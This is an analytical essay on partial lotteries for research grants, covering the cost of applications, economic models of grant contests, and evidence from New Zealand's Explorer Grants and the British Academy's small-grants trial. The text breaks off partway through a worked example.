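Saving applicants' time was a minor argument for lotteries at first. When Fang and Casadevall proposed a "modified lottery" for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2016, they listed ten advantages and called fairness the main one. They had reanalysed NIH grants that scored in the best 20% and found that, within this group, scores predicted a project's output barely better than chance. The NIH designed its review system when it could fund more than half of all applications, so panels only had to find the weaker ones. By 2016 some of its institutes could fund only about 10%, so panels had to make much finer distinctions.

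Their scheme is a threshold lottery. If the funder could pay for 10% of applications, the pool of meritorious ones might hold the best 20 to 30%, so each would have a chance of between a third and a half in the draw. Applications that lost would go into the next draw four months later, and nobody could have more than one application in a draw. Researchers would stop rewriting proposals that were already good enough. The complaint about repeated rewriting is still current. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes a Canadian panel that was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time. He and his colleagues are trying to bring a lottery into a small sleep research programme.

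Letting losing applications stay in the pool also affects the incentive to write well. If the chance of winning each draw is 40%, an application that stays in for up to three draws has a 78% chance of being funded, so passing review is worth almost twice as much as with a single draw. But the chance per draw would fall as unfunded applications piled up in the pool, unless their owners stopped submitting new ones.

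### What applications cost

Fang and Casadevall counted the cost of review, but applicants bear most of the cost of a funding scheme. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, 2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members for four British schemes. They put the total cost at 13% of the money awarded, of which applicants bore 89%, reviewers 7% and panels 4%. A draw that only shortened panel meetings would therefore save very little. Drawing lots before review can also save reviewers' time, and *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports lower estimated costs for a German scheme that did this. But large savings are possible only if applicants spend less time on proposals.

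In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) asked 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States about their latest application to a federal agency. On average, the lead researcher had spent 116 hours on it and the other investigators a combined 55 hours. The 116-hour average has become a standard figure. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives it as the time per proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), but the average also includes proposals to two other agencies, and the psychologists spent longer than the astronomers. If one application in five succeeds, researchers spend 855 hours on proposals for every award, about half a working year.

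Other estimates are higher. The median lead applicant in the British survey spent 25 days. Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, found that a new proposal for energy research in Austria took about 50 working days, or some 300 person-days for each proposal that won. Myers (2022), in *The potential benefits of costly applications in grant contests*, instead measured how much time American professors expected to spend raising funds, which was 7 hours a week, compared with about 19 on research. All these figures depend on what volunteers remember or forecast, and researchers who resent the paperwork may be more likely to respond. Only 9% of the applicants whom Pollitt and colleagues contacted about preparing a proposal replied.

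Competition for grants is probably growing. Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, rose by 60.4% in a year, according to Valvassori Bolgè. Unless budgets rise as fast, a smaller share of applicants can win.

### A model of the contest

A funder might gain more from choosing well than researchers lose by writing proposals, so long hours don't prove waste. Gross and Bergstrom built their 2019 model to compare the gain with the loss.

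In the model, each of many researchers has one project idea, worth *v* to science. In the main example, *v* runs from 0.25 to 1, and weak ideas are more common than strong ones. The funder can pay for a fixed share of the researchers, called the payline. It wants to fund the most valuable projects but cannot observe *v*, so it ranks proposals by their strength, *x*.

Writing a proposal takes time away from research, and its cost, *c*(*v*, *x*), is the science that the researcher could have done instead. A stronger proposal costs more, and a given strength costs less if the idea is good. In the example, *c* = *x*²/*v*. The researcher recovers a share *k* of the cost, one third as before. If *η*(*x*) is the success curve, she chooses the strength that maximises

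*v*·*η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*)·*c*(*v*, *x*).

In the earlier worked example, the other applicants' behaviour was fixed. Here the success curve depends on how strong everyone else's proposals are, so the solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no researcher would gain if they alone changed their choice.

The equilibrium is easiest to see when reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Suppose the payline is 15%. The project at the border of the top 15% is worth 0.71, so its owner would give up as much as 0.71 of other science to win. To keep out everyone below the border, the researchers above it must write proposals so strong that a rival at the border would only break even by matching them. They all write proposals that strong, and nobody else applies. Good ideas are easier to write up, so a researcher whose project is worth 0.9 loses a net 0.56 to writing and gains 0.34 overall.

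There is some support for the assumption that people with good ideas need less time to write a proposal. When Pollitt and colleagues adjusted for applicants' experience and other differences, the applicants who won had spent fewer days than those who lost. The assumption is also one explanation for why von Hippel and von Hippel found that hours spent were unrelated to success. If it holds, hours and success can be unrelated even though every applicant would improve her chances by working longer.

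Gross and Bergstrom measure a scheme by the average value of the projects it funds minus the average value lost to writing, both per award. With their example's numbers, their formulas for perfect reviewers give these results:

| Payline | Average value of a funded project | Lost to writing, per award | Gain to science, per award | Gain if grants also bring prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
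| 30% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

A lower payline selects better projects, but the effort of writing proposals rises faster than project quality. If the funder could pay for only one project out of a great many, the net gain would shrink to nothing. The runner-up's idea would be almost as good as the winner's, so the winner would have to put in effort worth nearly as much as the project itself to stay ahead.

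Gross and Bergstrom chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They show that the gain must vanish in this way for any such contest with perfect reviewers. With imperfect reviewers, the gain still falls as awards become very scarce, but not necessarily to zero. Evaluation noise helps here because the strongest researchers stop perfecting their proposals once panels can't see the difference.

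### Promotion and prestige

A grant may also bring its winner a promotion or a reputation. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes much of this to university administrators, who judge researchers by the grants they win. They do so partly because the overhead payments that come with grants have become an important source of income for universities.

Gross and Bergstrom add a private reward, *v*₀, to the value of winning. Researchers then spend more time writing proposals for the same number of awards, but the same people still win, so the funder gets no better projects. The table's last column sets *v*₀ at 0.25, and at a payline of 15% the scheme uses up slightly more scientific value than it produces. They argue that in that situation a funder would do better to spread the money evenly or pick researchers at random.

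Myers points out that economists would normally include the researcher's own benefit in the total. Adding back 0.25 for each award turns the loss of 0.04 into a gain of 0.21. But if a university has one chair to fill, promoting the award winner means not promoting a colleague, so Gross and Bergstrom's accounting, which leaves out the researcher's benefit, is closer to the truth.

They suggest that funders pay overheads separately from grants, partly on the basis of a university's recent scientific output. They also think an open draw could help indirectly, because administrators would find it harder to treat a grant as a measure of merit. If so, a lottery would reduce effort in two ways, by flattening the success curve and by making the prize smaller.

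### What the draw saves and what it gives up

Suppose that reviewers pass the best 45% of researchers and the funder picks a third of those at random, so that it still funds 15% overall. Passing review is then worth a third of a grant, so a researcher who only just passes will give up a third as much to do so. Everyone's expected benefit shrinks in the same proportion as what they give up to write a proposal. Gross and Bergstrom use this to prove that the gain per award depends on the share of researchers who enter the draw, not on the share who win. A lottery among the best 45% therefore has the same gain per award, 0.28, as a competition that funds 45%.

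The next table applies the formulas to 100 researchers and 15 awards. It adds a tiered lottery and a scheme that gives the money to researchers at random without asking for proposals.

| Design | Value of funded projects | Lost to writing | Gain to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal competition | 12.10 | 9.43 | 2.67 |
| Tiered lottery: best 5 win outright, 10 awards among the next 40 | 10.81 | 7.24 | 3.57 |
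| Threshold lottery: 15 awards among the best 45 | 9.97 | 5.74 | 4.23 |
| Random awards, no proposals | 7.50 | 0 | 7.50 |

The threshold lottery gives up about 2.1 units of project value and saves about 3.7 units of writing. Three times as many people write proposals as in the competition, but each loses 0.13 on average instead of 0.63. In NC State's *Using Economic Theory to Address Funding Scarcity*, Gross said that the time saved more than makes up for supporting slightly less promising science. The tiered lottery recovers about two fifths of the lost quality and brings back about two fifths of the saved writing. Gross and Bergstrom found the same kind of compromise in a lottery with three tiers.

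The last row shows a limitation of the model. Random awards do best because the worst idea in the example is still worth 0.25 and because the set of researchers is the same under every rule. In practice, free entry would attract people with nothing to propose. If one such person joined for every genuine researcher, the 15 awards would produce 3.75, less than the threshold lottery. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that a lottery might change who applies but leave that question to later work.

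The model also leaves out the risk that reviewers learn less from hurried proposals, because in the model a panel's accuracy depends only on how proposals rank against one another. If reviewers do learn less, the threshold lottery would admit more poor projects than the table shows.

Gross and Bergstrom doubt that a funder that ranks proposals can reduce applicants' effort simply by asking for shorter ones, because the size and number of the awards determine how much effort people make. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application for project grants, and researchers spent more time on it. Two NSF divisions adopted a two-stage process in 2012, partly to reduce the workload, and total work hardly fell. These two cases are weak evidence, and neither involved a lottery, but they suggest that a funder that wants applicants to do less work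 has to change what they gain by doing more. Gross and Bergstrom also criticise funders for playing down the role of chance, since applicants who don't realise how much luck is already involved will work too hard.

### Myers's reply

This calculation treats proposal writing as a loss, apart from the third that applicants recover for themselves. Myers objects that proposals may also produce value for other people, which applicants ignore when they decide how hard to work. For example, a researcher who works out a study design may share it with colleagues or publish the idea without the grant.

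His small model of identical scientists makes the condition exact. Let *V* be the value of the award to its winner, *n* the number of applicants, *x* the effort that each makes, *c* the cost of a unit of effort to the scientist and *w* its value to society. Each scientist chooses *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*cn*²). Compared with a random award, the competition adds

(*w* − *c*)·*n*·*x*

to the total, which is positive only if *w* > *c*. In the earlier example, ten applicants spend 360 hours between them. If each hour produces benefits worth half an hour, the lottery is better by 180 hours. If each produces benefits worth an hour and a half, the competition is better by 180. The ranking reverses at exactly one hour. More applicants raise the stakes either way, because total effort grows with their number.

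This model leaves out the benefit of selecting better projects, so Myers also added spillovers to Gross and Bergstrom's model. At one intermediate size of spillover, the gain per award was the same at every payline. With larger spillovers, a lower payline raised the gain, the reverse of Gross and Bergstrom's result.

The crossover in the example above is easy to find if writing proposals creates a fixed amount of value for others per unit of science that applicants give up to do it. The table gives the total gain to science for 100 researchers and 15 awards.

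| Value to others per unit of writing cost | Proposal competition | Tiered lottery | Threshold lottery | Random awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The competition does better than the threshold lottery once the value to others reaches about 0.28, and better than random awards once it reaches about 0.34. Since applicants recover a third of the cost of writing, the competition beats the threshold lottery when writing returns about 60% of its cost in total. That is a lower bar than *w* > *c*, because the competition also funds better projects.

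Real proposals may or may not meet this threshold. American scientists estimate that 38% of their proposal time contributes to their scholarship, which sounds close, but much of that benefit may be the applicant's own, which the model already counts. Myers's stronger argument is that science benefits other people so much that even a modest amount of real research in a proposal could be worth more than the effort. By the same reasoning, though, the research that applicants give up to write proposals is also worth more to society than to them, so it matters what they would otherwise do with the time.

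In Myers's survey, professors who planned more fundraising did not plan clearly less research. Either the hours for fundraising come from somewhere other than research, or writing proposals makes research more productive. Combining this with the 38%, he estimates that an hour less of fundraising removes 23 minutes of scientific work. Even on the estimate most favourable to critics of proposals, cutting that hour adds only about 12 minutes of research, so researchers would do 11 minutes less science and save 37 minutes of unscientific work. Myers doesn't say whether that is a good trade or whether current application processes are the best possible.

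### Research from proposals that fail

If writing a proposal is productive, even rejected applicants should benefit from it. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, compared 775 scientists who applied between 2008 and 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for joint research between institutions, with similar scientists at Swiss universities who had not applied. Applicants went on to publish more papers, in journals with a higher average impact factor, whether or not they won. They also wrote more papers with their fellow applicants, although their papers received fewer citations on average, perhaps because they had moved into unfamiliar fields. Winning made team members more likely to publish together, but it did not raise an individual's output.

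Myers cites similar findings elsewhere. Applicants tend to publish on the ideas in their proposals even without the grant, and several studies find that winning adds little to a researcher's publications.

These studies favour his view, but selection could explain part of the pattern. People apply when they have a new idea and willing partners, and both would lead to papers anyway. Ayoubi and colleagues used matching and a further statistical correction to deal with this, but neither can fully separate the decision to apply from the plans behind it. If winning adds little, that also supports the case for a lottery, because a funder loses little by drawing a slightly weaker project.

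A threshold lottery is more likely to cut the later hours of polishing than the work needed to take part. Sinergia applicants had to form a team and agree on a project, and they would have to do the same to enter a lottery. The astronomers and psychologists whom von Hippel and von Hippel surveyed generally agreed that writing a proposal sharpened their thinking, but those who spent more hours reported no greater benefits. Myers also assumes that returns diminish, describing the hundredth hour on a proposal as probably more wasteful than the first. If most of the benefit comes early, a partial lottery could keep much of it.

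For the same reason, Myers wants funders to consider what they ask applicants to do. He favours conceptual work, such as formulating the question and planning the research, over preliminary results that need money, because requiring these would put researchers without funding at a disadvantage.

### Rewarding finished research

Gross and Bergstrom suggest that funders that find a lottery politically impossible could instead award grants for research that people have already completed. The success curve would stay steep, but applicants would improve their chances by doing good science, so their effort would be productive even if they lost. According to Fang and Casadevall, the NIH already generally judges the scientists in its own laboratories on their recent accomplishments, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, does much the same. They also cite evidence that NIH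 grant holders who published more before an award published more after it.

The main drawback of rewarding past results is that the same people keep winning. This happens to some extent even when panels judge proposals. Von Hippel and von Hippel's survey included 50 researchers who applied in 2012 after applying in the previous three years. Of the 35 with a recent grant, 17 won another, while only 1 of the 15 without a recent grant won one. Rewarding past results openly could make it even harder for new researchers and historically excluded groups to get funded. Researchers would also work towards whatever measure of output the funder used, which would make it a less reliable sign of good science.

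Gross suggested to NC State that funders could limit these risks by combining methods, perhaps with a lottery only for established researchers. Newcomers would still have a strong reason to develop their proposals, at an age when they may learn most from doing so. Fang and Casadevall would instead put new researchers in a separate draw with better odds, which would give them a fairer chance of a first grant but less reason to improve their proposals once they were good enough to qualify.

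## New Zealand's Explorer Grants: a pass mark, then a draw

Supporters of partial lotteries predict that applicants will spend less time on proposals. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the country's main public funder of health research, has run such a lottery since 2013 and has asked applicants whether they spent less time. Most said the draw made no difference.

### How the scheme works

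Explorer Grants fund unconventional ideas before researchers have the supporting data that the council's larger schemes require. Each grant provides up to NZ$150,000 over a maximum of two years. The council was the first major government funder to award research money by lot. It thought that reviewers could not sensibly score risky ideas with unpredictable results against one another. It also thought that a draw was a fair and open way to choose between equally qualified applications.

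*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the process as it stood in 2019. Applicants wrote six pages without naming themselves. Three panel members each voted yes or no on whether the idea was "transformative" and "viable". A transformative idea could radically change what is known and was not just the next step in current work. A viable idea had a method that might work and a team that could make enough progress within the grant. Nobody scored or ranked the applications. Those with at least two yes votes went into a pool, where the council gave each one a random number in a spreadsheet and funded them from the smallest number upwards until the money ran out. The council told applicants whether they were declined, fundable but not funded, or funded, and any of them could apply again the next year.

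The Explorer Grants use the simplest form of threshold lottery. Improving an application greatly benefits an applicant who might fail, but does nothing for one who is sure to pass.

### The 2026 round

The scheme was still running in 2026. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven winning projects from that year's round, and the University of Otago won eight more.

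Recent rule changes affect the incentive. Under the Health Research Council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), an application must also be likely to advance Māori health, and the form has grown to seven pages plus 300 words on the expected impact. In previous years, an application went straight into the pool only if the online vote was a unanimous yes, and a committee discussed some of the others. Now two yes votes out of three are enough, and the committee no longer meets. This saves reviewers' time but probably makes the result noisier, because nobody can talk a colleague out of a hasty vote. Winners can now also spend the grant on their own salaries, so it may be worth more to them.

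The scheme's future is less certain. The government plans to abolish the council and move its funding role to a new body, according to a Ministry of Health notice in eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026). The council expects to offer 10 to 12 Explorer Grants in 2027, according to its *Research Investment Plan 2026/27* (2026). But its *Ideas funding* page showed no open round in early December 2026, whereas the previous round had opened on 20 November.

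### What applicants reported

The council emailed all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019 to ask whether knowing about the draw had affected the time they spent preparing. Of the 126 who replied, 75% said it made no difference, 16% said they spent less time and 5% said they spent more. The median estimate of the time an application took was 10 days.

The survey did not measure how much time people saved or added. If all applicants would normally take equally long, and those who spent less time halved it while those who spent more added half, total preparation time would have fallen by only about 6%.

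A quarter of respondents said the draw had affected how they approached or wrote the application, and fewer said it had affected how long they spent on it. One said they had concentrated on showing how the project met the "transformative" criterion because they knew the panel would not rank proposals.

These answers have several weaknesses. They are self-reported, and those who applied in 2013 were recalling work from about five years earlier. Four respondents said it was hard to estimate their time. The survey was anonymous, but the council ran it, and some people may have been reluctant to tell a funder that they made less effort.

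The low response from rejected applicants may matter more. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61% of those who won a grant replied, compared with 24% of those the panel turned down. If people who put in little effort were more likely to fail and less likely to answer, the survey missed many of those who had cut the time they spent on applications. The 2019 applicants are a better sample because 68% of them replied, and they did so before they knew their results.

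The median of 10 days is well below the 25 days that lead applicants reported in the British survey by Pollitt and colleagues. But the Explorer form is short and asks for little administrative detail, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the draw affected the time applicants spent.

### Why preparation still mattered

The scheme's own figures offer an explanation. The table covers the first seven rounds.

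| Year | Applications | Passed the panel | Funded | Chance of passing | Draw chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 15% | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 25% | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 16% | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 24% | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 38% | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 17% | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 31% | 63% |
| All years | 394 | 86 | 56 | 22% | 65% |

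The panel turned down 308 applications, and the draw eliminated only 30. In 2016 and 2018 the council could fund every application that passed, so the draw had no effect. Over the seven years, passing the panel gave an application an average 65% chance of a grant, with an expected value of about NZ$98,000.

The two-vote rule also made small improvements count. If each panel member independently votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of at least two yes votes is

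3*p*² − 2*p*³.

At *p* = 30%, the chance of passing is 21.6%, almost exactly the share of applications that passed. An applicant who raises each member's probability from 30% to 40% raises her chance of passing to 35%. Applications that pass have a 65% chance in the draw, so her overall chance of a grant rises from 14% to 23%. In a pure lottery with the same number of awards, it would have stayed at 14%.

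A proposal competition with the same money would have funded the top 14% of applications. The Explorer scheme passed the top 22% and funded about two thirds of them. Under the assumptions used earlier to express a draw as extra noise, this makes the reward for a slightly better application about 15% smaller than in the competition. If effort falls in proportion to the reward, as it did in the tournament example, someone who would have spent 12 days on an application in a competition spends about 10 in this draw. Few people could detect a difference that small in their own past behaviour.

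In 2013 the draw chance was only 18%, and the same calculation gives a reward about a third smaller. Applicants in that round would have had the most reason to cut their effort, but they couldn't have foreseen the odds, because it was the first round and the odds depended on how many applications the panel would pass. The next year applications fell from 116 to 24, which may mean that researchers responded to the poor odds by not applying.

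Some applicants, however, seem not to have weighed the odds. One wrote that they give everything their best shot "even when highly unlikely to succeed", and another was too excited about the project for the draw to matter. If most applicants kept working because the panel was strict, a funder with a lenient panel and a low draw chance should expect less effort. If they kept working out of habit or enthusiasm, that funder may see little change. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because every respondent faced a strict panel.

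### A pure lottery instead

The council's survey supports two opposite conclusions. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* recommends wider use of the design, and treats the lack of time savings as a sign that supporters may have overstated one of its advantages. It suggests that lotteries may save time only where there is little or no peer review. The Swedish sociologist Lambros Roumbanis sees this as the flaw in partial lotteries, because as long as reviewers screen proposals before the draw, researchers still have to write them and their colleagues still have to read them.

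Roumbanis would therefore remove the proposals. He wants governments to give much more of their research money directly to universities as block funding and to distribute the rest by pure lottery. He also distrusts the pass mark, because reviewers who screen quickly may reject unorthodox ideas as poor ones. The Explorer panels partly answer that objection by asking for unorthodox ideas, but they still have to decide which are viable.

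If every Explorer application took the median 10 days, researchers spent about 70 days on applications for each grant awarded, or roughly a third of a working year. People whose applications failed the panel spent 55 of those days. A pure lottery could save most of this time, but if the mix of applications had stayed the same, only about 12 of the 56 grants would have gone to applications the panel would have passed.

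Critics answer that a pure lottery also removes the reason to prepare. Roumbanis replies that researchers worked out their ideas and discussed them with colleagues long before they had to write proposals, and would do so again. They disagree about how much of this preparation researchers would do for its own sake. His plan would also shift the competition from grants to academic posts. If anyone with a post can expect research money, people will put their effort into the publications that get them hired. Much of that effort is productive, but competition for posts gives researchers who already have a permanent one little reason to do more.

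The Explorer draw gives some evidence on whether researchers need the grant to be productive, because chance alone decides which of the fundable applicants receive money. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, reports a comparison of 88 such researchers over an average of 3.8 years. Those who won published 0.95 times as many papers as those who lost, and their work received 1.06 times as many citations. The estimate for papers is compatible with anything from a third fewer to about 40% more, so the comparison can't settle the question. It also counts all of a researcher's papers, so it doesn't show whether those who lost the draw carried out the projects they had prepared.

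### Drawing before anyone writes

A funder can keep review and still save most applicants the work of writing a full proposal by holding the draw first. In this lottery-first design, researchers submit a short expression of interest, the funder draws some at random, and only the researchers drawn write full proposals. Reviewers then choose among the proposals as usual.

Funders are discussing the method with each other. The Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*, the programme for a meeting on 16 December 2026, describes two schemes that use it. Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for unorthodox ideas, attracted so much interest that its success rate fell. In its last two rounds it therefore fixed the number of full applications in advance and drew lots among the expressions of interest. Around 280,000 people could apply to Freiraum, a German programme for university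 teaching. In 2022 it took applications first come, first served, which rewards speed, and in 2023 it changed to a lottery-first design.

The order matters because it determines what an applicant knows when she writes her application. In a threshold lottery she still faces the draw, so the draw chance *d* reduces her marginal return to effort to *V*·*d*·*s*′(*e*). In a lottery-first design she has already won the draw, so her marginal return is *V*·*s*′(*e*).

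In the worked example, a careful proposal lost the applicant 4 hours on average and a thin one gained her 4 when a 30% draw followed review. If the same draw comes first, an applicant who gets through it gains 220 hours on average from a careful proposal and 60 from a thin one. Careful preparation is then clearly worthwhile, although a given proposal has the same overall chance of winning in either order.

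Whether drawing first saves time overall depends on how applicants behave when the draw comes last. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, applicants to a threshold lottery already reduce their effort in proportion to their chance in the draw. With 100 researchers and 15 awards, writing proposals for a draw among the best 45 used up 5.74 units of science. If the funder instead draws a third of the researchers first and funds the best 45% of their proposals, each writer makes three times the effort, but only a third as many write, so the total is still 5.74. However, reviewers get fuller proposals to judge.

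But the Explorer applicants said they had not reduced their effort. If that is how people behave, drawing first takes less of applicants' time than drawing after review, because those who lose the draw never write a proposal. The share of full applications saved equals the share of passing applications that a draw after review would reject. To fund 56 projects at a pass rate of 22%, the council would have needed about 257 full applications instead of 394, a saving of 35% before counting the time spent on expressions of interest. In 2016 and 2018, drawing first would have saved nothing.

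Holding the draw first has a drawback if preparing a proposal is productive. The Sinergia applicants described earlier formed teams and went on to publish together even when their applications failed. If the draw comes first, those who lose it may never form a team.

Because entering takes little time, the scheme can also attract many applicants. If an expression of interest takes two hours and getting through the draw is worth 220 hours, entering is worthwhile as long as the chance of being drawn is above about 1%. Unlike a pure lottery, though, the scheme gives people with nothing to propose no reason to enter, because they would still fail the review. The expression of interest has to stay short, and reviewers must not judge it, or applicants will start polishing it instead.

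### Accepting an open draw

The draw also has to be acceptable to applicants. In the council's survey, 63% accepted it for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other types of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% were against. Ten respondents suggested that outstanding applications should win outright and that the draw should decide only among the rest.

People's own results affected their views of the draw. Among respondents, 78% of grant winners accepted it, compared with 44% of those the panel had turned down. Winners were more likely to reply, so the figure of 63% is probably too high. If those who didn't reply had answered like respondents with the same result, about 55% of all 325 applicants would have accepted the draw. Among the 2019 applicants, who did not yet know their results, 74% accepted it.

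Some people resist lotteries for reasons other than the odds. In *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2025) ran two experiments in which participants chose how to allocate a reward to half of them. They could choose an open lottery or a procedure that was just as unpredictable and gave the same chance of success, but had no explicit draw. Participants tended to avoid the lottery, particularly when the alternative resembled selection on merit. They also preferred procedures that gave them some control.

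The lottery in these experiments could not have weakened anyone's reason to make an effort, since neither option gave people who tried harder a better chance. Participants seem to have disliked the visible draw itself. A funder whose panel can't tell its closest applications apart faces much the same choice, and may find that applicants prefer a partly arbitrary ranking to a draw with the same odds.

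A choice about a reward in an experiment is very different from a decision that affects a career, so the size of this aversion among researchers is unknown. The council's survey probably understates it, because everyone it contacted had applied to a scheme that openly advertised its draw, and researchers who strongly dislike lotteries may never have applied.

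## The British Academy's small grants: more applicants after the draw began

A draw may put off researchers who dislike lotteries, but it may also attract people who would never have entered a ranked competition. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022, and applications have since risen by well over half. It is less certain how much of the rise the draw caused, or whether the new applicants are weaker researchers.

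### A lenient pass mark

Small Research Grants provide up to £10,000 over a maximum of two years. They pay for travel, workshops or a research assistant, but not for the applicant's own time. Under the British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, assessors decide whether each application is fundable, considering the quality of the proposal, the applicant's track record, the method, the timetable and the costs. Every application that passes enters the draw, so the scheme is a threshold lottery. The first three-year trial of the draw ended in 2025, and the Academy has extended the trial by six rounds, to 2028.

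The British Academy (2025) made 212 awards from 1,200 applications in its 2025 round, a success rate of 18%. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applications have passed review in every round. At that rate, about 720 of the 1,200 would have entered the draw, each with a 29% chance of an award. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) puts the pass rate at about 50%, which would mean a 35% chance. The chance also changes between rounds. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* reports a success rate of 27% on some 900 applications, which implies a chance of about 45% in the draw if 60% passed review.

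New Zealand's Explorer Grants have a strict panel and good odds in the draw, while the Academy has a more lenient panel and poorer odds. Under the assumptions used earlier to express a draw as extra noise, the Explorer scheme reduces the reward for a slightly better application by about 15%. The Academy's 2025 round reduces it by about 56%, or 46% if only half of the applications passed the panel. So if a draw leads people to prepare less, the effect should be much easier to see at the Academy.

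The British Academy expects applicants to prepare less, and welcomes this. It argues in its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* that an application which only has to pass need not be "checked and edited time and time again", but gives no figures for the time saved. Applicants who lose the draw can resubmit the same application once without changes. At 2025 odds, an application that passes both times has a 50% chance of being funded over the two draws. Since the 2026–27 round, unsuccessful applicants have had to wait at least one full round before resubmitting.

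### Who applies now

The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports that the first two rounds with a draw brought in 1,702 applications, 32% more than the year before. The previous year's total was therefore about 1,290, or 645 a round if there were two rounds. By April 2025 the latest round had attracted more than 1,100 applications, which the Academy calls a rise of about 70% from "600 or so". The Academy probably rounded its starting figure down, since a rise to 1,100 is 83% from exactly 600 but 71% from 645. The 2025 round received 1,200 applications, 86% more than 645.

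With 1,200 applicants instead of 645, total preparation time falls only if applicants spend on average at least 46% less time than before, and most Explorer applicants reported no change. The Academy's assessors also have more applications to read. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which co-funds the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but with 1,100 applications this is possible only if they spend at least 41% less time on each one.

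The mix of applicants also changed. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications before the draw and 19% after it, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Black or Black British researchers' share of applications rose from 3% to 4%, and their share of awards from 2% to 3%. The distribution of awards across institutions changed less, with researchers who were independent or based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London winning 87% of awards, up from 85%, although some universities won their first grants from the scheme.

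Asian researchers' share of awards rose mostly because more of them applied. If their success relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their share would still have risen from 11% to about 16%. Selection appears to have played a larger role in the Times Higher Education figures for all non-white researchers. Their share of applications rose from 25% to 35% and their share of awards from 19% to 34%, and the growth in applications accounts for only about half of the rise in awards.

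Before the trial, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, the academics whom the Academy later commissioned to evaluate it, analysed earlier rounds. According to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding*, they found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. But their analysis could cover only people who had applied under the old rules. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that he had not anticipated the "signalling effect" of the draw, which brought in people who had previously ruled themselves out.

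Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...?*, tried to separate the effect of the draw from other changes. They compared applications for the small grants with those for the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, before and after 2022. Anything that made all Academy funding more attractive would have raised fellowship applications too, and the comparison removes that shared rise. They found about 500 additional applicants to the small grants each year. Applicant numbers rose in every group they examined, both at the large research universities of the Russell Group and at other universities, but rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

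This is the best evidence that something specific to the small grants attracted more people. The comparison cannot show that the draw was the cause, because other causes could also have affected small grants more than fellowships. For example, a lecturer who needs £5,000 for fieldwork would not apply for a fellowship instead. One of the three researchers, Ken Emond, also works for the Academy.

### Why a flatter curve attracts more people

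Noisier evaluation attracts more and weaker applicants, as mentioned earlier, and Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation in Nonmarkets* (2024), explain why. In their model, researchers know the merit of their own projects, *θ*, but reviewers see only a noisy score. The funder accepts every application whose score reaches a bar, *x̂*, and sets the bar so that it spends its whole budget. *W*(*θ*; *x̂*) is the chance that a project of merit *θ* reaches the bar, which makes it the success curve. If the grant is worth 1 and applying costs *c*, a researcher applies when

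*W*(*θ*; *x̂*) ≥ *c*.

Because the curve rises with merit, all researchers above a certain level of merit apply and the rest do not.

Suppose evaluation becomes noisier, which flattens the curve. If the funder moved the bar so that the researcher who was just willing to apply had the same chance as before, all the stronger researchers would win less often, and the funder would have money left over. To spend it, the funder lowers the bar, which raises everyone's chance, so some researchers with weaker projects find it worthwhile to apply. With a fixed budget, more noise always has this effect.

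Carnehl and colleagues point out that a lottery among borderline applications can create this noise, as can careless reviewing. A threshold lottery has the same effect because it limits even the best applicant to the odds of the draw, while the lower pass mark helps lower-ranked applicants.

### A worked example

Suppose 400 researchers are split into four equal groups, with projects worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. The funder has 60 grants, and applying takes effort worth a tenth of a grant's value, so people apply if their chance of winning is at least 10%.

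| Value of project | Chance in a competition | Applies? | Chance of passing review | Chance with review and draw | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 80% | 27% | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| 2 | 8% | No | 40% | 13% | Yes |
| 1 | 2% | No | 20% | 7% | No |

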